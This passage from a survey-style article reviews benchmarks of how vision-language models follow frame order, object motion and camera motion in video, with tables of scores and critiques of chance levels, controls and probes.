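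The leading models still differ on long games. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 96% on five swaps but only 34% on 16. The formula above predicts about 88% on 16 swaps if errors are independent and occur at the rate implied by the five-swap score. Claude's score on the picture game fell similarly, from 97.6% with ten swaps to 40% with 50, while GPT-6 Sol still scored 97% with 50. Missing frames can't easily explain the drop in the picture game, because every swap has its own image. Claude may skip or merge swaps when there are many, as the models that Baskar and colleagues tested did with separate events.

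## Do models use the sequence of frames or guess from still pictures?

The last frame of a shell game doesn't show where the ball is, but most video questions depend less strictly on the sequence of frames. For example, a model may correctly answer that a man is sitting down from a single frame of him bending over a sofa. To test whether models use the sequence, researchers remove or rearrange frames and measure how the score changes. The stronger models do use the order of frames, but on some tests much of the score doesn't depend on it. Models also often describe the usual course of events when the clip shows something else.

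### What each control can show

The simplest control mentioned in the first section gives the model only one frame. A lower score shows that the model was using information from the missing frames, though that information may just have been visible in a still picture, such as an object that comes into view later.

Shuffling keeps every frame and changes only the order, so a lower score suggests that the model was using the order. The score could also drop because a shuffled clip is unlike normal video, which may confuse a model even on questions where order is irrelevant. If the score stays the same, the model may still be able to follow motion, because the questions may not require it.

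Reversing a video keeps neighbouring frames together and the movement smooth, but a door that was opening now closes. A model that still describes the door as opening may have failed to detect the direction, or it may have detected it and given the more familiar description anyway.

The strictest control uses pairs of videos with the same people, objects and setting but different movement. The right answer to each question changes between the two videos, so a model that relies on still content or on the question's wording will give the same answer for both and get one wrong. Such pairs are hard to make because any unintended difference in position or lighting can become a clue to the answer.

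### Two videos, two questions

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 of these pairs. In one planned pair, a girl walking through a park gradually speeds up in one video and slows down in the other. The two questions are whether she speeds up and whether she slows down. The researchers recorded more than half of the videos themselves, and two reviewers had to approve every pair.

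Asking both questions about both videos gives four answers per pair, and a model gets credit only if all four are right. This changes the chance level, but by how much depends on how a model guesses:

| How the model guesses | Single answers right | All four right |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every answer | 50% | 6.25% |
| Gives a question the same answer for both videos | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses what each video shows, then answers both questions to match | 50% | 25% |

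The published chance level of 6.3% assumes four independent coin tosses (½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16). A model scores zero if it can't tell the videos apart and answers consistently. If it instead guesses for each video whether the girl is speeding up, and answers "yes" or "no" to match, it needs only two correct guesses, one per video.

A score between 6% and 25% is therefore ambiguous on its own, and most of the open models score in that range. The share of single answers that are correct helps to interpret such a score, because it is 50% for all three guessers. Qwen3-VL-8B got all four answers right in only 19.7% of pairs, but it got 64.8% of its 2,400 single answers right, far more than luck would produce.

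The table shows selected results in percent. The last three columns give the share of pairs with all four answers right for questions about what happened, how it happened (such as its speed, direction or force), and how several events relate.

| | Single answers | All four | What happened | How it happened | Relations between events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3 | 98.2 | – | – | – |
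| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 48.2 | 49.5 | 37.3 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 46.3 | 58.3 | 32.4 | 48.4 |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7 | 31.2 | 55.4 | 18.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.9 | 25.8 | 45.1 | 12.7 | 19.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 13.6 | – | – | – |
| Coin tosses | 50.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The human score is fair because four annotators divided the work so that each saw at most one of the four combinations in a pair and could not compare the two videos.

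Lucky guesses explain most of the gap between the first two columns, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that shortcuts inflate ordinary accuracy. On two-way questions, a model that knew 54.6% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 77.3%. GPT-5's 46.3% is a smaller drop when compared with 54.6%. The remaining difference arises because GPT-5 often gets only part of a pair right, and one wrong answer out of four loses the credit for the whole pair.

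Part of the gap between the models' scores and the human score comes from missing frames. The clips last 8.5 seconds on average, and the models in the table received one frame per second. At five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro rose to 56.2% and GPT-5 to 51.0%, but both scored lower at ten than at five. Reasoning before answering added 10.5 points for Qwen3-VL-235B on a sample of the pairs. It added 3.3 points for GPT-5, or six pairs out of 180.

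### GPT-5 without the order

The team also ran the other controls on GPT-5, again in percent:

| What GPT-5 received | Single answers | All four |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 77.3 | 46.3 |
| One random frame | 52.2 | 4.5 |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6 | 3.0 |
| No video | 47.3 | 1.5 |

Without the video, the prompts for the two halves of a pair are identical, so GPT-5 can answer them differently only through randomness in its replies. It behaves like a guesser that gives both halves the same answer and scores zero, so scores below 6.3% don't mean that it did worse than guessing.

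A single frame is almost useless for answering the questions, which shows that the pairs are well made. GPT-5's correct answers depend on something that shuffling destroys, probably the order of events. But the fall to 49.6% seems too large for lost order alone to explain. Some questions are about whether a movement was slight or broad, and a broad wave puts the arm further out in some frames whatever their order. A model that coped well with shuffled frames should still have answered a few of these correctly. The unusual input may have confused GPT-5 and caused some of the loss.

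### Forty kinds of generated scene

TimeBlind is designed so that still content doesn't help models answer. *Watch, Don't Glance* (Hanif, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRIP-V, a benchmark that better shows what models do when stills are of some help. It has 40 kinds of computer-generated scene, including gear trains, rope braids, jugs pouring into glasses and chess pieces that move several at a time. Software computes each answer from the simulation behind the clip. About 81% of the questions are flagged as asking about the course of events, such as how often a light flashed. The others can mostly be answered without following the course of events.

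Hanif and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models on 100,000 questions. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, got 55.6% right, and the weakest got 31.2%. A baseline that always picks the most common correct letter for that kind of scene and level of difficulty gets 28.1%. To correct for this, the team rescaled the scores so that zero matches the baseline and 100 is perfect. Qwen3.6-27B gets 38.2 on this scale.

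The controls used 10,000 of the questions. Some models received only the last frame, while others received 16 frames from the clip, first in order and then shuffled. The table shows adjusted points.

| | Full video | 16 frames in order | Same frames shuffled | Last frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.2 | – | – | 15.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 29.4 | 28.0 | 17.5 | – |
| Molmo2-8B | 26.0 | – | – | 19.8 |
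| Gemma-4-31B | 22.9 | 23.1 | 13.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 22.3 | – | – | 7.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 15.4 | 14.7 | 13.2 | – |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 11.8 | – | – | 10.2 |

With only the last frame, three of the five models tested lost 14 to 15 points. When the frames were shuffled, the two strongest of the three models tested lost about 10 points each. These losses show that these models use motion. Qwen3.6-27B, the best model overall, was not included in either test.

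Gemma-4-31B is the only model with results for both shuffled frames and a single frame, so its loss can be split between frame order and still content. Its score fell by about 10 points when the frames were out of order and by about 14 when it had one frame instead of the whole clip. The further drop of roughly four points came from losing the still content in the other frames.

The split between motion and non-motion questions is approximate. Shuffling the frames also lowered Gemma-4-31B's score by 7.3 points on questions without the motion flag. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next dropped 9.4 points on those questions, close to its 12.5-point drop on flagged ones. Some unflagged questions are about the final state, which a model can't identify without knowing which frame came last. But frame order should make no difference to a question such as how many gears a gear train has, so confusion from the shuffling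 may also contribute to these drops.

Other features of the set-up distort the figures in both directions. Gemma sometimes refused to answer from a single image, and the scoring counts a refusal as wrong, which makes the full video look more useful than it was. InternVideo2.5 normally compresses video heavily but received the single frame uncompressed. On unflagged questions it scored 5.1 points higher with that frame than with the video, which hides a 4.3-point gain from the video on flagged questions. The clips also have a clock in the corner, so a capable model could in principle put shuffled frames back in order.

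The scores are only for quick answers, because Hanif and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode where they could and capped every reply at 16 tokens. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-6 Sol greatly on the shell game, so some of these models might also do better if allowed to reason. The hardest level had questions about what would have happened if something had been different, and eight of the eleven models scored within about six adjusted points of the baseline on it.

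Three people answered 7,720 of the questions and got 91.2% right, while Qwen3.6-27B got 61.1% right on the same questions. Their median time per clip was 8.9 seconds, which is hardly enough to watch an average clip of 7.7 seconds and answer ten questions about it, so the timer may have covered only part of the work.

### A scene in strips

Combining what different frames show is a separate skill from using their order. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, the source of the near-chance scores on camera motion mentioned earlier, tests this skill by replacing each original frame with four mostly black ones, each showing 24 of the picture's 128 vertical strips. The visible strips change from frame to frame until every part of the scene has appeared.

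The change hardly affected people's answers. On questions about the order of events, they still correctly answered 97% of the questions they had got right on the normal video. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74% to 8%, and GPT-5-nano from 57% to 19%.

Those figures overstate the failure, because the models could choose "Cannot determine from the video". When they had to pick a real answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 51% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, instead of 11%. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, but the model evidently got more from the strips than 8% suggests and often gave no definite answer when it had the option. People also have an advantage because their eyes blend pictures shown in quick succession, while a model receives every black frame separately.

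A second version of the test checks whether the black areas alone cause the problem. REVEAL cut still pictures into quarters and showed the quarters either one after another or together in a 2-by-2 grid. It used pictures whose content can't be worked out from any single quarter, such as one with a word written across the middle. Scores are out of 100.

| | One quarter at a time | All four in a grid |
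|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 6 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4 | 48 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 2 | 49 |

The models could read most or about half of these pictures when the pieces were side by side, so the difficulty is in joining pieces across frames. This fits the first section's account of vision encoders that barely compare frames. The team found no exchange of information between separate groups of frames inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder. The model also couldn't follow a coloured line from one group to the next, however thick the line was.

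But nothing moves in the quartered pictures, and the order of the quarters doesn't matter. A model could fail this test and still notice that a ball was on the left in one frame and on the right in the next, because that requires remembering one position rather than rebuilding a picture.

### The candle that grows back

Another REVEAL test used clips played backwards. In one, a melted candle grows back, but the model described ordinary melting. In another, water rises out of a cup and back into a beaker. When asked about anomalies, neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-5-nano reported any.

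These are single examples, but scores on related clips show the same pattern. The team inserted faults into ordinary footage and asked models to describe each clip and say whether anything was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91.3% of the visual faults, such as a colour shift or a pasted-in aeroplane, but only 30.6% of the temporal faults, such as shuffled frames, missing stretches and scenes from two videos mixed together. Qwen2.5-VL-72B caught 56.2% of the visual faults and 2.8% of the temporal ones. People caught 97% of the temporal faults. Every clip had a fault, so the scores don't measure how often a model would raise a false alarm.

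The GRIP-V results show that false alarms matter. Some GRIP-V clips contain one broken rule, such as an illegal chess move. Qwen3.6-27B, Molmo2-8B and Keye-VL-1.5-8B nearly always answered that nothing was wrong, and identified none of the 25 illegal moves. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was better at finding violations but was right about only 14.2% of the clips without one.

A model that describes a reversed clip as normal may either fail to register the direction or register it and then override it. REVEAL argues for the second explanation, using linear probes trained to tell forward clips from reversed ones in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Guessing would give the probes 50% accuracy.

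| Where the probe reads | Directions read correctly |
|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 73.1% |
| Projector | 71.3% |
| Language model, layer 3 | 66.2% |
| Language model, layer 9 | 67.9% |
| Language model, layer 18 | 51.4% |
| Language model, layer 26 | 53.0% |

As with the probes of leftward and rightward motion, the probe itself may have produced the first two results by comparing successive moments. The team accepts that these two results aren't comparable with the others.

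Inside the language model, the probe reads only the last visual token. The drop in its scores between layers 9 and 18 is real but may have little to do with overriding. The last visual token comes before the question, and by layer 18 the model may have passed the information on to later tokens, which the probe doesn't read. The early scores are also open to doubt, because the last token could mostly reflect the last frames. A clip that ends with a whole candle is probably running backwards, and a probe can learn that from a still. The team lists the lack of a single-frame baseline among the benchmark's limitations.

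### Catching a swap, choosing a clip

When models are asked directly about frame order, they don't have to volunteer that something looks wrong. In *What's the Catch?*, Hradil and Sánchez Villegas (2026) gave models sequences of four to eight frames, at least a second apart, showing colliding objects, street driving or competitive diving. They swapped two neighbouring frames in half of the sequences and asked the models whether each sequence contained a swap.

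The best score by any of the five small open models was 57.4%, where chance is 50%. As a check, the researchers replaced one frame with random noise instead, and the best score rose to 99.6%. This shows that the models could find an odd frame in a sequence, but little more, because noise is so conspicuous. Clearer differences between the swapped frames helped only slightly, longer sequences didn't help, and having the models reason before answering had mixed effects. People got between 75.0% and 91.7% right, depending on the kind of footage, so some of the swaps are hard to see.

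When models were told that two frames had been swapped and asked to locate the swap, the best score was only 43.2%. The published chance levels make such scores look better than they are, because they count any two frames as a possible answer even though the prompt says that the swapped frames are neighbours. For the diving sequences, which average 4.5 frames, guessing among neighbouring pairs would be right nearly 30% of the time, not 13.2%. Qwen3-VL-8B was strongly biased towards the second position, wherever the swap was.

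*Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the altered clips among the answers. A model watches a normal video of someone at home and has to choose the frames that come just before or after a named action. One option is correct, one shows the correct frames in reverse, one is a shuffled selection from the whole video, and one comes from the wrong side of the action. Kimi-K2.6 scored highest at 33.45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30.00%. Chance is 25%.

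A model that found the right stretch of video but couldn't tell forward from backward would score 50%, so telling direction can't be the only difficulty. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning reached option B but its final answer was C, which suggests another difficulty. People scored only 44%, so the task is a poor measure of how far models fall short.

When the options were written descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.87%. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the gap to the switch from text to pictures, but the text version also has wrong options that are easier to rule out. Two of them describe actions from other videos, so a model that recognises what happens in the clip can eliminate them and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly between the other two. With harder text options, the score fell only to 71.48%, so the easier options may not explain the whole gap.

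Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on one task in the same benchmark. It saw the start of a simulated clip of stacked blocks and had to pick the true continuation over a reversed one, a scrambled one and the opening played backwards. It chose correctly 69.62% of the time, compared with 80% for people and at most 41.8% for the other models.

### How much of a score depends on order?

The controls on GPT-5 and the larger Gemma and Qwen models are the best evidence that models use the sequence, because they compare each model with itself on the same questions. The failures to spot reversed or swapped frames don't contradict this evidence, because a model can use the order of frames to answer a question about a gear without checking whether the order makes sense. The swap test also covered only small models, and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL did better on it than the 4-billion version.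 Similarly, in GRIP-V, shuffling the frames lowered Gemma-4-12B's score by only 1.5 points but the 31-billion version's by 10.1.

Even so, the content of individual frames accounts for a large share of some scores. After the frames were shuffled, Gemma-4-31B kept 56% of its adjusted points in GRIP-V and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next kept 63%, while GPT-5 kept none in TimeBlind. This difference may come from the questions rather than the models, because a still image can help answer many questions in GRIP-V but almost none in TimeBlind.

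Molmo2-8B's results on both tests show how much the questions matter. In GRIP-V, it still scored 19.8 with only the last frame, compared with 26.0 normally, which suggests it mostly guesses from stills. In TimeBlind, where guessing from stills earns no points, it scored higher than any other open model, including one with 235 billion parameters. It can use movement, but a test with easier clues doesn't measure how well.

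## Can models separate the camera's movement from the object's?

A model that compares frames in the right order still has to work out whether the object moved, the camera moved, or both did. Models in 2025 were poor at telling these cases apart, and most couldn't even name a simple camera movement in a still scene. It is less certain where in the models the failure arises.

### How the movements add up

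An object's path across the picture depends on its own movement, on the camera's shift from one place to another and on the camera's turn. Take an object near the middle of the picture, at distance Z. If it moves a distance m to the right while the camera shifts s to the right and turns right by an angle θ, it travels across the picture by about

Δx = f·m/Z − f·s/Z − f·tan θ

A positive result means movement to the right. The camera's focal length f, in pixels, converts angles into distances across the picture. The effect of a shift shrinks with distance Z, which is why fence posts rush past a train window while the hills behind them hardly move. The effect of a turn doesn't depend on Z, so near and far things move by the same amount.

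Suppose a person is five metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a wall behind the person is ten metres from the camera. The person walks one metre to the right, and the camera moves half a metre to the right and turns right by 10 degrees. The table gives the resulting movement in pixels, with minus signs for leftward movement.

| | Own movement | Camera's shift | Camera's turn | Total |
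|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 5 m away | +200 | −100 | −176 | −76 |
| Statue, 5 m away | 0 | −100 | −176 | −276 |
| Wall, 10 m away | 0 | −50 | −176 | −226 |
| Distant hill | 0 | 0 | −176 | −176 |

The person walks right but drifts left in the picture. To recover the true movement, a viewer can first use the hill to measure the camera's turn, which moved the hill 176 pixels left. The wall, ten metres away, moved 50 pixels more than the hill, so the camera also shifted half a metre sideways. Anything standing still five metres away should therefore have moved 276 pixels left, as the statue did. The person, also five metres away, ended up 200 pixels to the right of where they would have been if they had stood still, which means they walked one metre to the right.

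Comparing an object with its background isn't enough to tell whether the object is moving. In the image, the statue shifts 50 pixels further left than the wall, as if it were sliding, although it stands still. To avoid this mistake, a viewer needs at least a rough idea of how far away each one is.

Movement towards or away from the camera mostly changes an object's size in the picture, and this change is ambiguous in the same way. A car looks larger whether it approaches the camera or the camera approaches it.

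### Asking about the observer and the object

*DSI-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can separate the camera's movement from an object's. It has 943 short videos and more than 1,700 four-option questions about the camera, an object and the scene around them. The camera and the object can each travel, turn or do both, which gives nine combinations, and in some clips one of them stays still. The models received five frames per second.

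The questions about movement ask how something moves relative to its own starting position and orientation, so a person who faces the camera and steps towards the right of the picture has moved left.

To cancel biases, the team also made three other versions of each clip, one mirrored, one played in reverse, and one both. A car that drives forward in the original also drives forward in the mirrored version but backward in the two reversed ones, so a model that always answers "forward" gets two of the four right.

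Under the stricter of the two published scores, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers at least three of the question's four versions correctly. Random guessing achieves this 5.1% of the time (13 chances in 256). The published chance rate of 0.05% is apparently the proportion 0.05 with a percent sign added.

Zhang and colleagues published scores for six types of question rather than for each of the nine combinations. The table shows some of these scores as percent correct. SpatialTrackerV2 is a program that reconstructs the paths of the camera and objects in three dimensions, not a vision-language model.

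| | Object's movement, observer still | Object's movement, observer moving | Observer's movement, scene still | Observer's movement, scene moving | Change in distance | Relative orientation | All | Three of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5 | 44.8 | 54.9 | 40.4 | 69.8 | 47.9 | 46.9 | 27.1 |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 45.5 | 42.9 | 50.8 | 39.2 | 79.7 | 38.5 | 45.7 | 25.3 |
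| Seed-1.6 | 45.3 | 45.2 | 35.0 | 35.5 | 54.2 | 41.5 | 41.4 | 16.1 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 37.3 | 33.9 | 61.8 | 30.9 | 40.6 | 17.4 |
| GPT-5 | 43.4 | 36.7 | 39.1 | 34.6 | 73.6 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.4 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 34.6 | 58.2 | 39.7 | 39.6 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 42.4 | 39.7 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 56.0 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 15.5 |
| Nova Pro | 38.9 | 37.3 | 34.6 | 28.6 | 46.0 | 15.3 | 34.1 | 13.3 |
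| SpatialTrackerV2 | 46.4 | 50.4 | 42.0 | 39.0 | 27.1 | – | 42.4 | 35.7 |
| Random choice | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 5.1 |

After the correction for lucky guesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score drops from 46.9% to about 29%. The models did best on questions about whether the observer and the object were getting closer together or further apart, which can often be answered from the change in the object's apparent size without working out which of them moved. The team published no human score, so some of the models' errors could come from unclear questions.

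Zhang and colleagues conclude that otherwise equivalent questions are consistently harder when the camera or the object moves. Their scores only partly support this. When the camera moved, the 12 vision-language models lost an average of only two points on questions about the object. They already scored poorly on these questions when the camera was still, so camera movement can't be their main difficulty. A larger difficulty may be translating what happens in the picture into the object's own "forward" or "left".

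The reverse effect is clearer in the stronger models. On questions about the observer, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.5 points lower when the scene contained movement, and Seed-1.6-Vision scored 11.5 points lower. Five of the 12 models scored somewhat higher, but they were not far above chance on the still scenes, so their scores had little room to fall. The still and moving scenes are different videos, so their content may account for some of the drop.

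SpatialTrackerV2 trails Gemini on single answers but leads by almost nine points on the stricter score. Its mistakes depend less on whether a clip is mirrored or reversed, as expected of software that calculates positions instead of relying on what usually happens. The team also helped it by correcting the objects' outlines and supplying their orientations by hand.

Increasing Qwen2.5-VL's size from 32 to 72 billion parameters raised its score on single answers by 2.9 points but lowered its score on the stricter consistency measure by one point. Having the models reason before answering changed their overall scores by between −2.0 and +2.8 points.

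### How the answers go wrong

In one clip, a car drives forward and turns left while the observer moves forward. A model detected that the car crossed the picture from left to right and inferred that the observer was moving left. It attributed all of this apparent motion to the camera, which amounts to setting the car's own movement to zero in the formula above.

Models also make the opposite mistake and attribute the object's movement to the camera. When asked how the camera moved in another clip of a car, Qwen2.5-VL-72B assumed that the camera was following the car as it drove forward, and answered "forward-right". GPT-5 gave the same answer because the car grew larger, although a car approaching a still camera also grows larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the opposite answer, "backward-left".

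Third, models confuse turning with travelling. Zhang and colleagues found that models judge the observer's movement by which side of the scene comes into view. But new scenery appears on the right both when a camera turns right and when it shifts right. To tell the two apart, a model has to check whether near objects moved further across the frame than distant ones.

A bias toward forward motion adds to the problem. The models chose answers containing the word "forward" far more often than those answers were correct, and even described fixed statues as moving forward. The team suspects that this bias comes from the training data, because animals, people and vehicles mostly move forward in ordinary footage.

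Sometimes two models infer the same movement but describe it in different reference frames. In a clip of a person who stays in the middle of the picture while the background slides left, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both inferred that the person was moving to the picture's right. Gemini added that the person was facing the camera and answered "left", while GPT-5 answered "right".

### Naming a camera movement when nothing else moves

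*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* uses a simpler test, in which the scene is still and only the camera moves. The test asks which of six movements the camera makes: a pan left or right, a tilt up or down, or a zoom in or out. People got 98% right, and chance is 16.7%.

| Model | Points above or below chance | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +7.6 | 24.3 |
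| Qwen3-VL-235B | +4.6 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.6 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | +1.3 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −0.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −1.4 | 15.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | −2.4 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | −3.0 | 13.7 |

A model that could tell pans, tilts and zooms apart but guessed their direction would score 50%. No model came close to that, so telling direction can't be the only difficulty.

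The scores below chance (16.7%) are probably just luck, though REVEAL treats them as evidence of a bias against the right answer. The published percentages fit a test with 300 clips, 50 for each movement, and a guesser's score on that many clips can easily vary by four points either way. A model that always gave the same answer would score exactly 16.7%, so that kind of bias wouldn't explain the lower scores either. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly above chance, with Qwen3-VL-235B just outside the range that luck would explain.

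Software makes the clips by sliding a flat picture sideways for a pan or vertically for a tilt, and by gradually cropping and enlarging it for a zoom. If rows are numbered from the top, as usual, an upward tilt in the published recipe moves the visible window down the picture, which is the wrong direction. People still identified every tilt correctly, so the mistake is probably in the write-up rather than the clips.

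When a real camera moves, near and far objects often shift by different amounts in the image, which doesn't happen when a flat picture slides. The team therefore made another version with objects at different depths and a properly simulated camera, but the models improved by only about two points. Longer clips, higher frame rates and stronger zooms didn't help either.

Real driving footage was no easier. Asked whether the car carrying the camera changed lanes, people made no mistakes, while Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 24 of 118 lane changes (20%). Its overall accuracy implies that it also reported a change in about 11 of the 82 clips without one (13%), so it did not report lane changes much more often when they happened than when they didn't.

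*CaMo* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people sense their own movement through the inner ear, while a model has only the pictures. This can't explain the gap between people and models on these tests, because someone watching the clips on a screen gets no help from the inner ear either.

### Is camera motion missing inside the model?

To find out where the failure starts, REVEAL trained linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to distinguish panning left, panning right, zooming in and zooming out. Against a chance level of 25%, the probes scored 39.3% on the vision encoder's output, 37.8% after the projector and between 32.8% and 37.4% inside the language model. REVEAL concludes that the encoder never records camera motion in a usable form, so no change to the later stages could recover it.

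The scores are low but above chance. On 320 test clips, random guessing would score 25%, give or take about five points, and even the lowest result is almost eight points above 25%. The features therefore contain at least a little information about camera motion.

Even so, the results for object motion differ sharply from those for camera motion. Lee and colleagues could read an object's direction at every stage of LLaVA-Video-7B, though the model failed to connect it to the right answer. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because they also probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model REVEAL used, and read the direction correctly 95.8% of the time at the position just before the answer.

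Lee and colleagues used clips of a single object on a still background, so the object's early and late positions were enough for the probe. In a pan, everything moves, and no single object's position gives the answer. Because REVEAL also never used the same scene for both training and testing, the probe has to learn a pattern that works for any scene.

The features given to the probe make this even harder. At the encoder and projector, REVEAL averages the features over all positions in the picture, keeping only their order in time. For at least some of the clips, the software places two copies of the picture side by side and slides a window across them, so whatever leaves on one side comes back on the other. Suppose the picture has four columns, A B C D. Partway through, a pan to the right shows B C D A and a pan to the left shows D A B C. The four columns have the same average in both.

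Real features also reflect a patch's position and surroundings, so their average will change a little, but averaging still removes much of the evidence that distinguishes one pan from the other. It does less harm when a single object moves against a fixed background, because any change in the average must then come from the object. Lee and colleagues used videos of this kind, and they still got 98.1% when they averaged over positions to probe the visual tokens inside LLaVA-Video's language model.

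Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because a zoom changes what the picture contains. A probe that recognised both zooms and guessed between the two pans would score about 75%. A shortage of training clips may also have contributed. The probe had only 1,280 clips to learn from, and at the encoder each pair of frames adds 1,280 numbers to its input, so even eight pairs come to 10,240.

Inside the language model, REVEAL again read the last visual token, which comes before the question, while Lee and colleagues read the answer position, which comes after it. Perhaps the model gathers information about movement from the earlier tokens only when a question requires it.

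These probes therefore show only that camera motion is hard to read from certain summaries of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's features. The features themselves may still contain it. A fairer comparison would use the same model, keep the features from different parts of the picture separate, and probe the position where the model answers a question about the camera.

*Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) partly addresses this with a stronger probe, a small network that can give some features more weight than others. The probe's accuracy on Qwen2.5-VL's vision encoder peaked at a fairly early layer and fell in later ones. This suggests that the encoder picks up some camera motion, which then becomes harder to recover as the encoder turns the picture into features that describe content. Accuracy also fell when the researchers averaged over time instead of using a component that compares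 successive moments.

*CamChoreo* (2026) likewise describes the geometric signals in vision encoders as weak, and tries two ways of strengthening them. The first gives the language model extra tokens from a separate program that estimates the camera's position and orientation in each frame. The second trains a small network to predict those tokens from the encoder's existing features, which can work only if those features contain some information about the camera's movement.

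### Imagining a movement instead of seeing one

*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses still images to test how well models reason about moving objects. The model gets one image and a sentence saying how far an object moves and in which direction. It then answers a question about the resulting scene, such as whether the object would now be closer to the camera than another one. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, does better than people on this test.

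The real images come from videos of robots moving things on tabletops, and the simulated ones show rooms in computer-generated homes. The table gives selected scores, in percent, before any training on questions like those in the test.

| | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77.2 | 64.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest reasoning effort | 89.9 | 60.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, lowest reasoning effort | 85.3 | 56.6 |
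| GPT-5.6 Luna, lowest reasoning effort | 65.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Random choice | 37.6 | 35.8 |

The sentence describes the movement and the viewpoint stays fixed, so the model never has to detect a movement, compare frames or allow for a moving camera. GPT-6 Astra's lead on real scenes is therefore not evidence that it can separate camera motion from object motion in a video. It does suggest that the model could work out the consequences of a movement it had correctly identified.

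In a control test, Liu and colleagues showed the models the real scene after the movement and asked the same question, so the models no longer had to imagine the result. GPT-6 Astra gained only 3.1 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B gained 13. Having to imagine the result accounts for about 30% of GPT-6 Astra's errors on real scenes. The rest come from misreading the picture, or possibly from errors in the answer key, which relies on depth estimates from software.

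People seem to have had more trouble updating the scene. They got 84% of questions right when the movement left the answer unchanged, but 68.5% when it changed the answer. They were also weak at judging whether objects were within a given number of centimetres of each other, which two participants said felt unnatural from a single image. GPT-6 Astra's lead was twice as large on these distance questions as on questions about which object was closer or further left. The robot videos are public, so the models may also have seen some of them in training.

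On the simulated scenes, people scored higher than every model that had no special training, but their lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to be sure of. The human score comes from 120 answers, so the true score could be anywhere between about 55% and 72%.

GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the simulated left-or-right questions correctly but only 23% of those asking for the three closest objects, on which people scored 25%. Seeing the scene after the movement didn't raise its overall score on the simulated questions, so Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to estimating distances from one picture. The same weakness would matter with a moving camera, because a model that misjudges an object's distance will also misjudge how much of the object's movement in the picture comes from the camera.

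## Is first-person footage harder than third-person footage?

Scores on VLM4D don't show that first-person footage is harder for models, although their trouble with camera movement suggests it should be, since a worn camera hardly ever stays still. Of the 23 models, 13 did better on first-person clips and 10 on third-person ones, and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The two groups of clips also differ in so many other ways that even a large gap would be hard to interpret.

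### What changes when the camera is on someone's head

Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) explain in their survey, *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, that head turns cause large, unpredictable movement and blur. They cite work in which stabilising first-person video around the wearer's hands improved recognition of the steps in a task by 17%. Stabilising a video removes movement but leaves its content alone, so this is good evidence that the movement itself makes recognition harder, though recognising a step isn't the same as judging a direction.

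Hands and tools also block the view. When someone screws a lid onto a jar, their fingers cover the part that is turning. A worn camera shows only a small part of the scene, so objects leave the picture when the wearer looks away and may not return until much later. Object-tracking programs score far lower on EgoTracks, a first-person test, than on conventional tests, because objects vanish and the programs have to find them again. VLM4D's clips last only a few seconds, so they don't include the longest absences.

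In first-person footage, the person acting is mostly out of sight. In a third-person clip of a man turning left at a corner, the viewer can see his body turn. In a clip from a camera on his glasses, the only evidence is the way the street moves across the picture, and it moves in much the same way if he just turns his head. Answering a question about the wearer's movement therefore means working out how the camera moved, with all the difficulties described in the previous section.

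Other differences make first-person footage easier. The wearer's hands and the objects they hold are usually close to the lens and near the middle of the picture, so a moving object covers many visual tokens instead of one or two. The camera also tends to point at what the wearer is attending to, which is often what a question is about.

### Whose left?

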